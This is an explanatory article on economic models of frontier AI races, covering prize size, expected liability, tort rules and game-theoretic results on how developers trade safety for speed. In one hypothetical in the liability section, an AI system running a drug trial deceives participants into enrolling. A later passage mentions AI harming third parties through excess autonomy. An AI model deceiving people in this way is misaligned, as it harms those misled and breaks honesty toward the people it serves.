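# Winner-take-all prizes and expected liability in economic models of AI races

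## How the prize and the lawsuit enter a developer's decision

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each tries to release stronger models before its rivals do. Economists study such contests with race models, in which developers trade safety for speed because the first to finish gains most. A developer whose system hurts people may also have to pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to slow down. The strength of that reason depends on the developer's expected liability, which is the chance of harm, times the chance that a claim succeeds, times the sum that claimants can collect.

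The prize, written V, is what a developer gains by finishing first instead of second. If a company would be worth $150 billion after finishing first and $100 billion after finishing second, its prize is the $50 billion difference, not its total market value.

### Why finishing first might pay far more

In a winner-take-all market, nearly all the profit goes to one firm. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give several reasons why AI might become such a market. Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to run, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. One model can also serve many industries. Spending on computing power for frontier systems had been roughly tripling each year, and as the cost of entry rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether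 it will grow faster than the cost of entry.

Customers and their data may strengthen a leading AI developer, though less than they strengthened leading social networks. A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when somebody else joins. Habit still keeps users from switching, and their conversations supply training data, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard such data as the main source of a model's quality. Rivals may find business customers harder to win over. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that adapts a developer's AI for its own users and learns to do so more cheaply with experience. That experience ties the company to its first supplier, though less tightly if the company can apply what it has learned to a rival's model.

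The argument for a very large prize rests mainly on AI that speeds up AI research. A developer with better internal models can build the next model faster, then use that model to speed up work on the one after it. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and they think it could put the leader far enough ahead to dominate the market, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

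Some of this acceleration is already visible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the true productivity gain, and it found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. In September, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

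This does not show that a lead will widen. Amodei describes the same acceleration across the industry, and if every developer's tools improve together, the gap between them need not grow. The loop produces a single winner only if the leader keeps its best tools to itself and those tools matter more than what followers can copy.

A lead may also bring advantages outside the product market. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) lists easier access to capital and possibly geopolitical leverage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that an early leader can also buy up chips, data and researchers while they are scarce.

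### Why the prize may be smaller

So far, followers have caught up quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that models with freely downloadable weights took to match the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the strongest of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The leading companies' models also have similar scores. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, listed its score on one widely used index as 55. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google tied at 53, and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 at twice Kimi's price.

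Close substitutes push prices down. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a model in September 2026 that it promoted on value for money, and that rival releases wiped out much of that advantage within 24 hours. New companies have also been able to enter the market. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group with an interest in showing that the market is competitive, also finds that leaders keep losing their place. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes the most categorical sceptical position, arguing that models have become commodities and that no winner-take-all outcome exists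 at that level of the industry.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the public gap may understate the real one. Price wars also do not rule out an eventual winner. Korinek and Vipra note that digital platforms competed at a loss for years before a shake-out left one or a few with monopoly profits.

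The race may also be perpetual, a possibility Askell and colleagues describe, with companies competing to stay ahead and never reaching a final invention. V is then the extra profit a company earns while its lead lasts, plus the value of its head start in the next round. If leads last three months and confer no head start, V is modest. Followers can even benefit from being behind by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes. If each lead makes the next one more likely, V may be enormous. Today's market looks more like the first case, but a developer acts on the prize it expects, so one that believes each lead helps it win the next will race for the larger sum.

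### What a claim for damages does

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. The claimant must normally prove that the defendant caused the harm. Under negligence, the claimant must also prove that the defendant took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, no matter how careful it was. If an AI system disables a hospital's computers even though its developer ran every customary test, the developer would owe nothing under negligence and the full loss under strict liability.

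The damages multiplier is the total award divided by the harm. It is one when the award includes only compensatory damages, which repay the loss, and higher when it also includes punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant or deter others.

A developer that releases a risky model collects the revenue, while people who had no say in the release bear much of the risk. The economic case for liability starts from this externality. The legal scholar Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability corrects it directly by making developers bear the risks they create. If a company must pay for all the harm it causes, a test that costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm saves it money, so it will run the test without a regulator's order. This reasoning requires that all valid claims succeed and that the company can pay. If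 only half of valid claims succeed, damages must be twice the harm to give the same incentive.

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence for frontier AI. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field, and developers would have a reason to look for new safety methods, while negligence requires them to use only established ones. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. This reply is weaker when a developer's work benefits people who never pay for it, because the developer would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would use subsidies to address this problem.

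Weil also gives an example of punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen. An AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant another $20 million, so that the developer pays for the risk it took. Total damages would then be 201 times the harm the participants suffered. Weil acknowledges that American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that they are reluctant to approve high multiples.

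### The decision at the margin

A developer rarely chooses between safety and recklessness as a whole. It decides whether to run one more round of tests, or whether to hold a model back for three more weeks. If it cares only about money, it cuts a safety step when

**Δw × V > Δh × s × min(D, K)**

The left side is the developer's expected gain from the time it saves, and the right side is the rise in its expected liability. Δ means "the change in", and min(D, K) is the smaller of D and K. The values below are for the invented company with the $50 billion prize, which is considering skipping three weeks of tests.

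| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Δw | Rise in the company's chance of finishing first | 2 percentage points, from 50% to 52% |
| V | Prize for finishing first instead of second | $50 billion |
| Δh | Rise in the chance that the company's system causes a given disaster | 1 percentage point, from 1% to 2% |
| s | Chance that a claim succeeds after the disaster | 50% |
| D | Damages that the court would award | $300 billion |
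| K | Collectable assets: the most that claimants can take, including insurance | $80 billion |

Skipping the tests brings the company an expected gain of 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. It adds only 1% × 50% × $80 billion, or $400 million, to expected liability, so the company skips them. But this also raises the expected harm to other people by 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion, so the tests were worth three times the $1 billion the company expected to gain by skipping them.

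The $400 million is less than the $3 billion because half of the claims fail and the company cannot pay most of what it would owe. If it had enough assets to pay in full, it would face $1.5 billion of added liability and would run the tests. A developer's liability, L, is the smaller of the award, D, and the most it can pay, K. Once D exceeds K, a larger award does not increase L.

The decision depends on the size of the prize and on how much skipping the tests raises the company's chance of winning it. With these figures, the company would keep the tests if V were below $20 billion. It would also keep them at the full $50 billion if skipping them raised its chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, for an expected gain of $50 million. Liability is therefore most likely to make a developer keep precautions that take little time and prevent much harm. It has the least effect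 on long delays near the end of a close race.

The condition treats the chance of harm as something the developer chooses. Amodei defends this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the odds are not fixed, because whether people can misuse a system depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Many race models also assume that only the winner's system can cause the disaster. The chance of harm, h, is then the developer's chance of winning multiplied by the disaster probability, p, which is the chance that the winner's system causes the harm given the care its developer took. Skipping a test raises both factors, because it makes the company more likely to win and its system more dangerous.

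The right side depends on the legal rule. The $400 million figure applies under strict liability, where the company pays for a disaster whether or not it ran the tests. Under a negligence rule, if courts regard the tests as part of reasonable care, a company that runs them owes nothing. Skipping them exposes it to liability for the whole 2% chance of disaster, which raises its expected liability by $800 million. If courts do not regard the tests as part of reasonable care, skipping them does not increase the company's expected liability.

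The condition leaves out several things. An accident may drive away customers or bring regulation, and Askell and colleagues count both among the ordinary reasons companies make safe products. They also observe that employees and managers care about more than profit, which usually favours caution, so they treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case. One omission works in the opposite direction, because a developer that speeds up may push its rivals to take less care, and Weil accepts that no court would hold it liable for an accident at a rival's company.

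Whether expected liability is large enough to change decisions depends on how real awards and collectable assets compare with the value of leading. Liability may also restrain some developers more than others. A developer with $80 billion to lose and a rival with $1 billion may face the same law and the same prize, but in the example the rival's added liability would be $5 million instead of $400 million. If the richer company runs the tests and the rival does not, the rival becomes more likely to finish first. Friedman quotes Musk as saying that he dragged his feet on AI until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not", after which he preferred to take part.

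Liability can therefore change the total risk in two ways. The care effect is the fall in risk from each developer taking more care. The selection effect is the change in risk from a different developer winning, and it raises risk when the new winner is more reckless. Liability makes the race safer only if the care effect is larger than any such increase.

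## Race models in which nobody can be sued

Most formal models of AI races leave out lawsuits. A developer whose system causes a disaster loses its own future profits but compensates nobody, so these models show how much care developers would take if their expected liability were zero. Nearly all of them treat the disaster as a shared catastrophe, which harms all developers alike, whoever caused it.

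### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that many later papers extend or respond to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

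The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example, the probability of disaster is therefore 80%, but it would have been 40% if the stronger and more careful team had won.

If the AI works, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. At zero enmity a team does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity therefore gives teams a reason to try to win, as the prize, V, does.

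After a disaster, every team receives zero. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the disaster need not be extinction, because the payoffs would be the same if an accident led to a complete ban on the technology.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n equally placed teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

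**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

or at complete safety if the right side is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the disaster probability is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, so the team is less likely to bear the added risk of its own shortcut, while the shortcut improves its chances as much as before. A higher μ makes the race safer because differences in capability then matter more and shortcuts gain less.

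### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these disaster probabilities when μ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
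| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk of disaster is lowest when capabilities are unknown. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s, so it holds back only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

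Of the three cases, this one is closest to today's market, where the leading AI models have similar public test scores. In the economic model, the race is dangerous when the lead is small.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, because then only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the probability of disaster then falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

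No payoff in the model is below zero. A developer whose AI causes a disaster loses the prize but pays nothing to victims. At full enmity, a team that is sure to lose already expects a payoff of zero. A disaster would not lower that payoff, so the team will accept almost any risk for a chance of winning. Yet the teams take some care, because a disaster would ruin their own prize. If μ is at least e × n and nobody knows any capabilities, they choose complete safety even though nobody can sue them.

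A smaller prize also makes firms more careful. Bova and colleagues add a pledge by every firm to give away part of its winnings. Suppose the winner gives half to certain causes, and the firms regard winnings going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. The leader that was 0.3 ahead can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48, although a disaster is no worse for it than before.

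### Racing for a prize with negative expected value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and the chance of doom rises.

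When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm may as well try to win.

As an invented example, suppose safe AGI is worth $10 billion to the winner and nothing to the loser, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm $30 billion. Winning is then worth −$2 billion on average and losing −$9 billion. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar "suicide region", in which actors deploy early despite a negative net present value.

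The same logic explains why a company might race while asking for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a believable promise to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) presents an earlier model, in which rivals differ in how much they value winning. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but a catastrophe occurs if any player exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Only the loosest choice affects the risk, so a player that is stricter than some rival can relax to that rival's level and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. All players therefore end up at the same level, which is determined by the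 player that values winning most. A measure that made only the other players value winning less would not change that level.

The resulting risk can be high even when nobody values the prize much. In Polborn's worked example, the prize is worth a tenth of what each player would lose in a catastrophe. With two players, the safest equilibrium has a 7% chance of catastrophe if looser restrictions give a moderate advantage, and 42% if the advantage is ten times as decisive. With five players, the figures are 4.5% and 32%.

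Two competitors are thus the worst case in Polborn's model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues usually find that more teams mean more danger. The results differ because the players in each model take different amounts of the risk into account. In Polborn's model, a player that moves ahead of the others raises the risk for everyone and suffers the full loss, however many rivals it has. Extra rivals only make a small advance less likely to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team bears the risk of its own shortcut only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. If liability drove some developers out of the race, the two models would give different answers about whether the race became safer.

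### Stopping and slowing down

In the models above, developers choose their level of care once. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop developing for good. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears, and each keeps earning from the technology it has.

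If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as another month of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. Once the chance of disaster exceeds the percentage gain, the race does not continue in any equilibrium, because each firm knows that the other will stop as soon as it does.

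The limit depends on how much the firms gain at each other's expense. In one example, each firm's profit grows with its technology, and the two firms may also compete for market share. With the values Fudenberg and Koh use, development stops at a technology level of 1.0 if the firms always share the market equally. If better technology wins a larger share, the limit rises to 3.5.

Slow detection can remove the limit. A firm that stops first loses business while its rival continues, and the danger remains. If the rival takes long enough to notice, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, which makes an eventual disaster certain. Strong distrust has the same effect, because a firm that expects its rival never to stop gains little by stopping. Even when detection is fast enough to end the race, each firm would rather stop second, so both may go past the limit.

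*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the most capable system gets further beyond the level that safety research can handle. Firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high, with the leader pausing to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

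These firms lose only their profits in a disaster. They may therefore race at a risk that is small compared with their profits but unacceptable to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would race in fewer situations if they took any of society's losses into account. Requiring firms to pay damages to victims is one way to make them consider those losses.

### Gan's split between the contest and the uncounted risk

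Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing. One is the contest, in which a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. The other, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe starting at one of three labs destroys the value of all three, but the lab that adds the risk counts only its own loss.

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, while safety research always gets 5%. Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems.

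Gan models a race among three labs and compares it with a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their combined payoff. Two intermediate cases each remove one cause of racing and leave the other in place.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, but each lab counts all the risk its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
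| No contest, but each lab counts only its own loss | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing it after labs start counting all the risk they add accounts for only 39%. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65% of the reduction to the contest and 35% to the uncounted risk.

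The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A lab that counts a third of the risk it adds will accept three times as much risk for every month it gains, including the months it gains on its rivals. Gan measures this by how far cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, must fall before a lab will accept one more month of delay. The required fall is about 0.083 for a racing lab and 0.0275, a third as much, for a lab that counts all the risk its research adds but still wants the prize. The second figure is still 11 times the 0.0025 required under the common rule.

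These figures all rest on illustrative assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that share. The 18 months are therefore an input to the model rather than a prediction. The 69 months and the split between the two causes are results, but they depend on the same inputs.

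The contest matters less if the danger is lower. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in the race at 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted risk explains more than half. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted risk are enough in the model to explain why labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger from AI at 5% to 10%, so the large role of the contest depends on a pessimistic assumption about the danger.

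In the 75% case, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53% with two labs and rises to 81% with four. It falls to 49% if a head start is half as decisive. Forcing every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety lowers the risk only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder. If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, it achieves about a quarter of the rule's benefit.

### What liability could change

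Developers in these models are careful only to the extent that a disaster hurts them. If an AI system shuts down hospitals but its developer can go on selling it, the developer keeps its profits and so has no reason in the model to prevent the harm. Liability would increase caution most in such cases. It may do much less when a catastrophe also destroys the developer, since little would remain to pay the claims.

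Labs that are made to count the harm still compete with each other. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33% when the labs count all the risk to the three of them, which is still far above the 6% under a common rule. But Gan includes only the losses of AI companies. A developer that also had to pay for harm to the public, and was able to, would have a stronger reason to slow down than any lab in the model.

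Unlike the others, *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that pay for some or all of the harm an unsafe product causes. Two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first and release later. Early release reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows.

An invented example shows how the payment competes with the advantage of being first. Suppose a safe product earns a lone seller $1 billion in each of two periods, there is a 50% chance that both products share a dangerous flaw, and testing would always find it. A firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market, 20 percentage points more than an equal share. It has a 50% chance of enjoying that advantage, so the advantage is worth $100 million on average.

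| Liability for an unsafe product | Expected result of releasing untested, before the first-mover gain | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | −$50 million | Both release early |
| $1.3 billion | −$150 million | Both release early or both wait, depending on what each expects of the other |
| $1.5 billion | −$250 million | Both wait and test |

In all three rows, the firms would earn more in total if both waited. At $1.1 billion, each still releases early because the $100 million gain exceeds the expected loss. At $1.3 billion, a firm waits if it expects its rival to wait, but releases early if it expects its rival to do so, since the two would then share the loss from early release. At $1.5 billion, the first-mover advantage is unchanged, but liability outweighs it.

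More liability is not always better in this model, because firms can also release too late when each waits to learn from the other's experience. Weil would subsidise developers whose work benefits people who do not pay for it, whereas in this model the solution is to lower their liability. For example, if consumers gain twice as much as the developer earns, a developer without rivals should be liable for a third of the harm.

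When developers have rivals, Choi and colleagues recommend combining liability with measures that shrink the first-mover advantage and make AI systems less alike, so that they are less likely to share flaws. They doubt that policymakers can do much about the advantage or the similarity, and suggest that direct regulation of risky releases may be necessary.

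## Race models in which the developer pays for harm

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms either release a product immediately or test it first. Developers can usually also choose how much to cut safety, and liability then affects how much risk they accept. A hypothetical contest between two labs shows how that risk depends on how large the liability is relative to the prize.

### A contest with liability

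Each lab chooses its disaster probability, p. Riskier development is faster, so lab 1 wins with probability p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂). The loser gets no prize and owes no damages. If both labs accept a 20% risk, each has an even chance of winning. If one accepts 30% instead, its chance rises to 60%.

Suppose that a disaster occurs with probability p, destroys the prize, V, and makes the winner pay L. The expected value of winning is then (1 − p)V − pL, or V − p(V + L).

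When both labs have the same p, a lab that raises its risk by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/(4p). But it would have won anyway with probability one half, and in that case the extra risk costs it ε × (V + L). The lab stops adding risk when the gain equals the cost:

**(V − p(V + L)) ÷ 4p = (V + L) ÷ 2**

Solving for p gives

**p = V ÷ (3(V + L))**

If the winner keeps the prize after a disaster and only has to pay damages, winning is worth V − pL. The same steps then give p = V ÷ (3L), capped at 100%.

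| Liability | Risk if a disaster destroys the prize | Risk if the winner keeps the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 100% |
| 1% of the prize | 33.0% | 100% |
| One third of the prize | 25% | 100% |
| Equal to the prize | 17% | 33% |
| Ten times the prize | 3.0% | 3.3% |

For labs that would keep the prize after a disaster, a liability below a third of the prize changes nothing.

The labs' choice of p depends only on the ratio of the liability L to the prize V. Multiplying both by ten also multiplies the gain and the cost of extra risk by ten, so the labs choose the same p. If a disaster destroys the prize, a $10 billion liability halves the risk in a race for $10 billion but lowers it by only a third of a percentage point in a race for $1 trillion.

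Even the most reckless development may carry a risk far below 100%. If the maximum is 5%, labs that keep the prize accept the full 5% until liability exceeds 6.7 times the prize. Below that level, the better chance of winning outweighs the small chance of having to pay.

The percentages also depend on how strongly speed affects the odds of winning. In the invented contest, a lab that takes twice its rival's risk is twice as likely to win. Gan bases the odds on arrival dates, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If doubling the risk quadrupled the odds in the invented contest, the labs would choose 50% with no liability and 25% with a liability equal to the prize. With five labs and the original odds, they would choose 44% and 22%. Liability equal to the prize halves the risk in each case, but the remaining risk is higher when there are more labs or when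 speed affects the odds more.

Liability also influences a developer only through the risk it believes it is taking. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a single developer that is more optimistic than the public about its product. They find that charges based on expected or actual harm generally fail to produce the best decision if the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. In the invented contest, suppose both labs think their systems are half as dangerous as they are. With a liability equal to the prize, they take a 33% risk, the same as labs with accurate beliefs take when they face no liability. Tripling the liability would bring the risk back to 17%, but a regulator could choose that figure only if it knew how optimistic the labs were.

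### How large damages should be in a patent race

The contest model predicts the risk at each level of liability, but it does not show which level a court should choose. In traditional models, that choice depends on harm alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that these models show surprisingly little interaction between market structure and the best liability policy. Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, find a strong interaction when firms race to invent a product.

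In Baumann and Heine's model, n firms compete for a patent. The first to succeed gets a monopoly, and the others get nothing. Each firm chooses its speed, which is its chance of success in each period. Working faster makes the invention more expensive. It also raises the expected harm to buyers, because it leaves less time to find defects. Baumann and Heine give the example of a copier that Xerox rushed to develop because of Japanese competition. A wiring fault discovered during pilot production led to more than $1 million in equipment costs.

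A firm that compensates buyers in full bears the whole cost of the harm its product causes. But when it works faster, it reduces its rivals' chances of winning the patent, and it ignores their loss. A damages multiplier above one can offset this.

Suppose n firms are in the race, each expects a profit of E from taking part, and one of them works 1% faster. Its rivals together lose 1% of (n − 1) × E, scaled by the firm's chance of winning and by the time until it wins. The expected harm from its product is x × d, where x is the chance of harm and d is the size of the harm. Expected harm rises by e%, where e is the elasticity of harm with respect to speed.

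If the damages multiplier is m, the firm pays m − 1 times that increase in addition to full compensation. The same scaling applies to this payment, so it cancels. The extra payment equals the rivals' loss when (m − 1) × e × x × d = (n − 1) × E, which gives

**m = 1 + (n − 1) × E ÷ (e × x × d)**

Suppose three firms each expect $100 billion from the race, expected harm is $5 billion, and e is 1. Before scaling, a 1% increase in one firm's speed costs its two rivals $2 billion in total and adds $50 million of expected harm. The extra damages must therefore be 40 times the harm, which makes the multiplier 41. If the $5 billion represents a 5% chance of $100 billion in harm, a court would have to award $4.1 trillion if that harm occurred.

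The result depends heavily on the profit at stake. If each firm expected $1 billion instead of $100 billion, the multiplier would be 1.4. A firm without rivals would pay only for the harm.

Punitive damages in this model are meant to slow the race, and they do not depend on whether the firm was malicious or reckless. The multiplier is higher when speed has less effect on safety, because working faster then adds little to expected damages and each dollar of harm has to carry a larger penalty. If e were 0.1, the multiplier would be 401.

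The victims in the model are buyers, but an AI disaster may hurt people who never used the product. Buyers cannot observe how fast a firm worked, but they estimate the danger correctly on average. They also pay more for a product if they would receive 41 times their losses after an accident. The higher price compensates the winner for the expected punitive damages, so the threat of damages slows the race without reducing the prize.

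Bystanders pay the developer nothing, so punitive damages owed to them also reduce the value of winning, and a smaller multiplier is enough. Reworking Baumann and Heine's calculation for bystanders gives a multiplier of about 25 in the example, if discounting of future profits is negligible. The same figure applies if buyers receive compensation and the state receives the punitive part. Baumann and Heine suggest considering this arrangement so that punitive damages do not encourage people to sue for the wrong reasons.

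Regulation can replace some or all of the punitive damages. Baumann and Heine add an agency to the model that must approve the product and is less likely to approve a rushed one. If working 1% faster lowers the chance of approval by 0.5%, the punitive part of the multiplier falls from 40 to 20, with the other values unchanged. If it lowers that chance by 1% or more, punitive damages are unnecessary. Baumann and Heine also accept that damages should be lower if one firm's invention helps other researchers.

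Chen and Hua, in a *The Economic Journal* paper that does not model a race, also find that liability above the actual harm can be beneficial. They study AI that harms third parties because it has too much autonomy, and higher liability for ordinary losses can reduce that autonomy. For extreme risks, where full liability is impractical, they find that regulation can perform better.

A higher multiplier also has no effect once the award exceeds the developer's collectable assets.

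### A charge equal to the harm

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) examines how much developers would delay release if they had to pay for the expected harm but nothing more. Two firms improve their AI systems until they release them. Systems released later are better and safer, but the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Each firm pays a tax at release that depends on the harm its system is expected to cause. For a solvent firm that cares only about average profit, the tax is like strict liability in which all damages are collected.

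| | Release time | Harm, if a perfect system is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Tax equal to expected harm | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Social optimum | 2.64 | 0.005 |

(The harm figures follow from Qi's formulas. One unit of time is long enough for a system to reach 63% of its maximum quality.)

The tax closes 54% of the gap in social welfare but only 18% of the gap in release time, because the earliest delays prevent the most harm. The firms still release too soon, since each wants the larger share of the market. Qi concludes that the tax needs to be combined with another measure, such as a minimum quality standard.

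A larger tax could also delay the first release. Solving Qi's example again with higher taxes shows that the first firm would wait until 2.64 only if the tax were about 113 times the expected harm. Like the multiplier of 41 in the patent race, this multiplier is large because the charge has to offset the advantage of being first as well as the harm.

### When the catastrophe hits every developer

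In the contest and the patent race, developers that lose the race bear none of the harm from a disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first released in 2025, revised May 2026), David Tan analyses a race in which a disaster ruins everyone. He argues that the size of the disaster does not affect the decision to race.

Two players, such as the United States and China, are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, which pays an investment cost, I. If the system is safe, the leader gains its full value, V. With probability p it is unsafe, and each player suffers ruin, R. If the follower gets no share of a safe system, the expected payoffs are:

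| Player | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Leader | (1 − p)V − pR − I |
| Follower | −pR |

The term −pR appears in the payoffs from both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The player prefers to lead whenever (1 − p)V is greater than I. A follower suffers the same ruin as a leader, so a larger R makes both choices worse by the same amount.

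Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the investment costs 100, and each player would lose 1,000 in a ruin. A player prefers leading to following once a safe system is worth more than 100 ÷ 0.8, or 125. The leader does not break even until the value reaches 375, because it also has an expected loss of 200 from ruin (20% of 1,000). Tan calls the range between 125 and 375 the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect a loss. At a value of 200, for example, the leader expects −140 and the follower expects −200.

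If ruin cost 10,000 instead, players would still race at 125, but the leader would break even only at 2,625. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can avoid a nuclear war, so the more destructive that war would be, the stronger its reason to hold back. In the AGI race, holding back gives no protection if the rival deploys an unsafe system.

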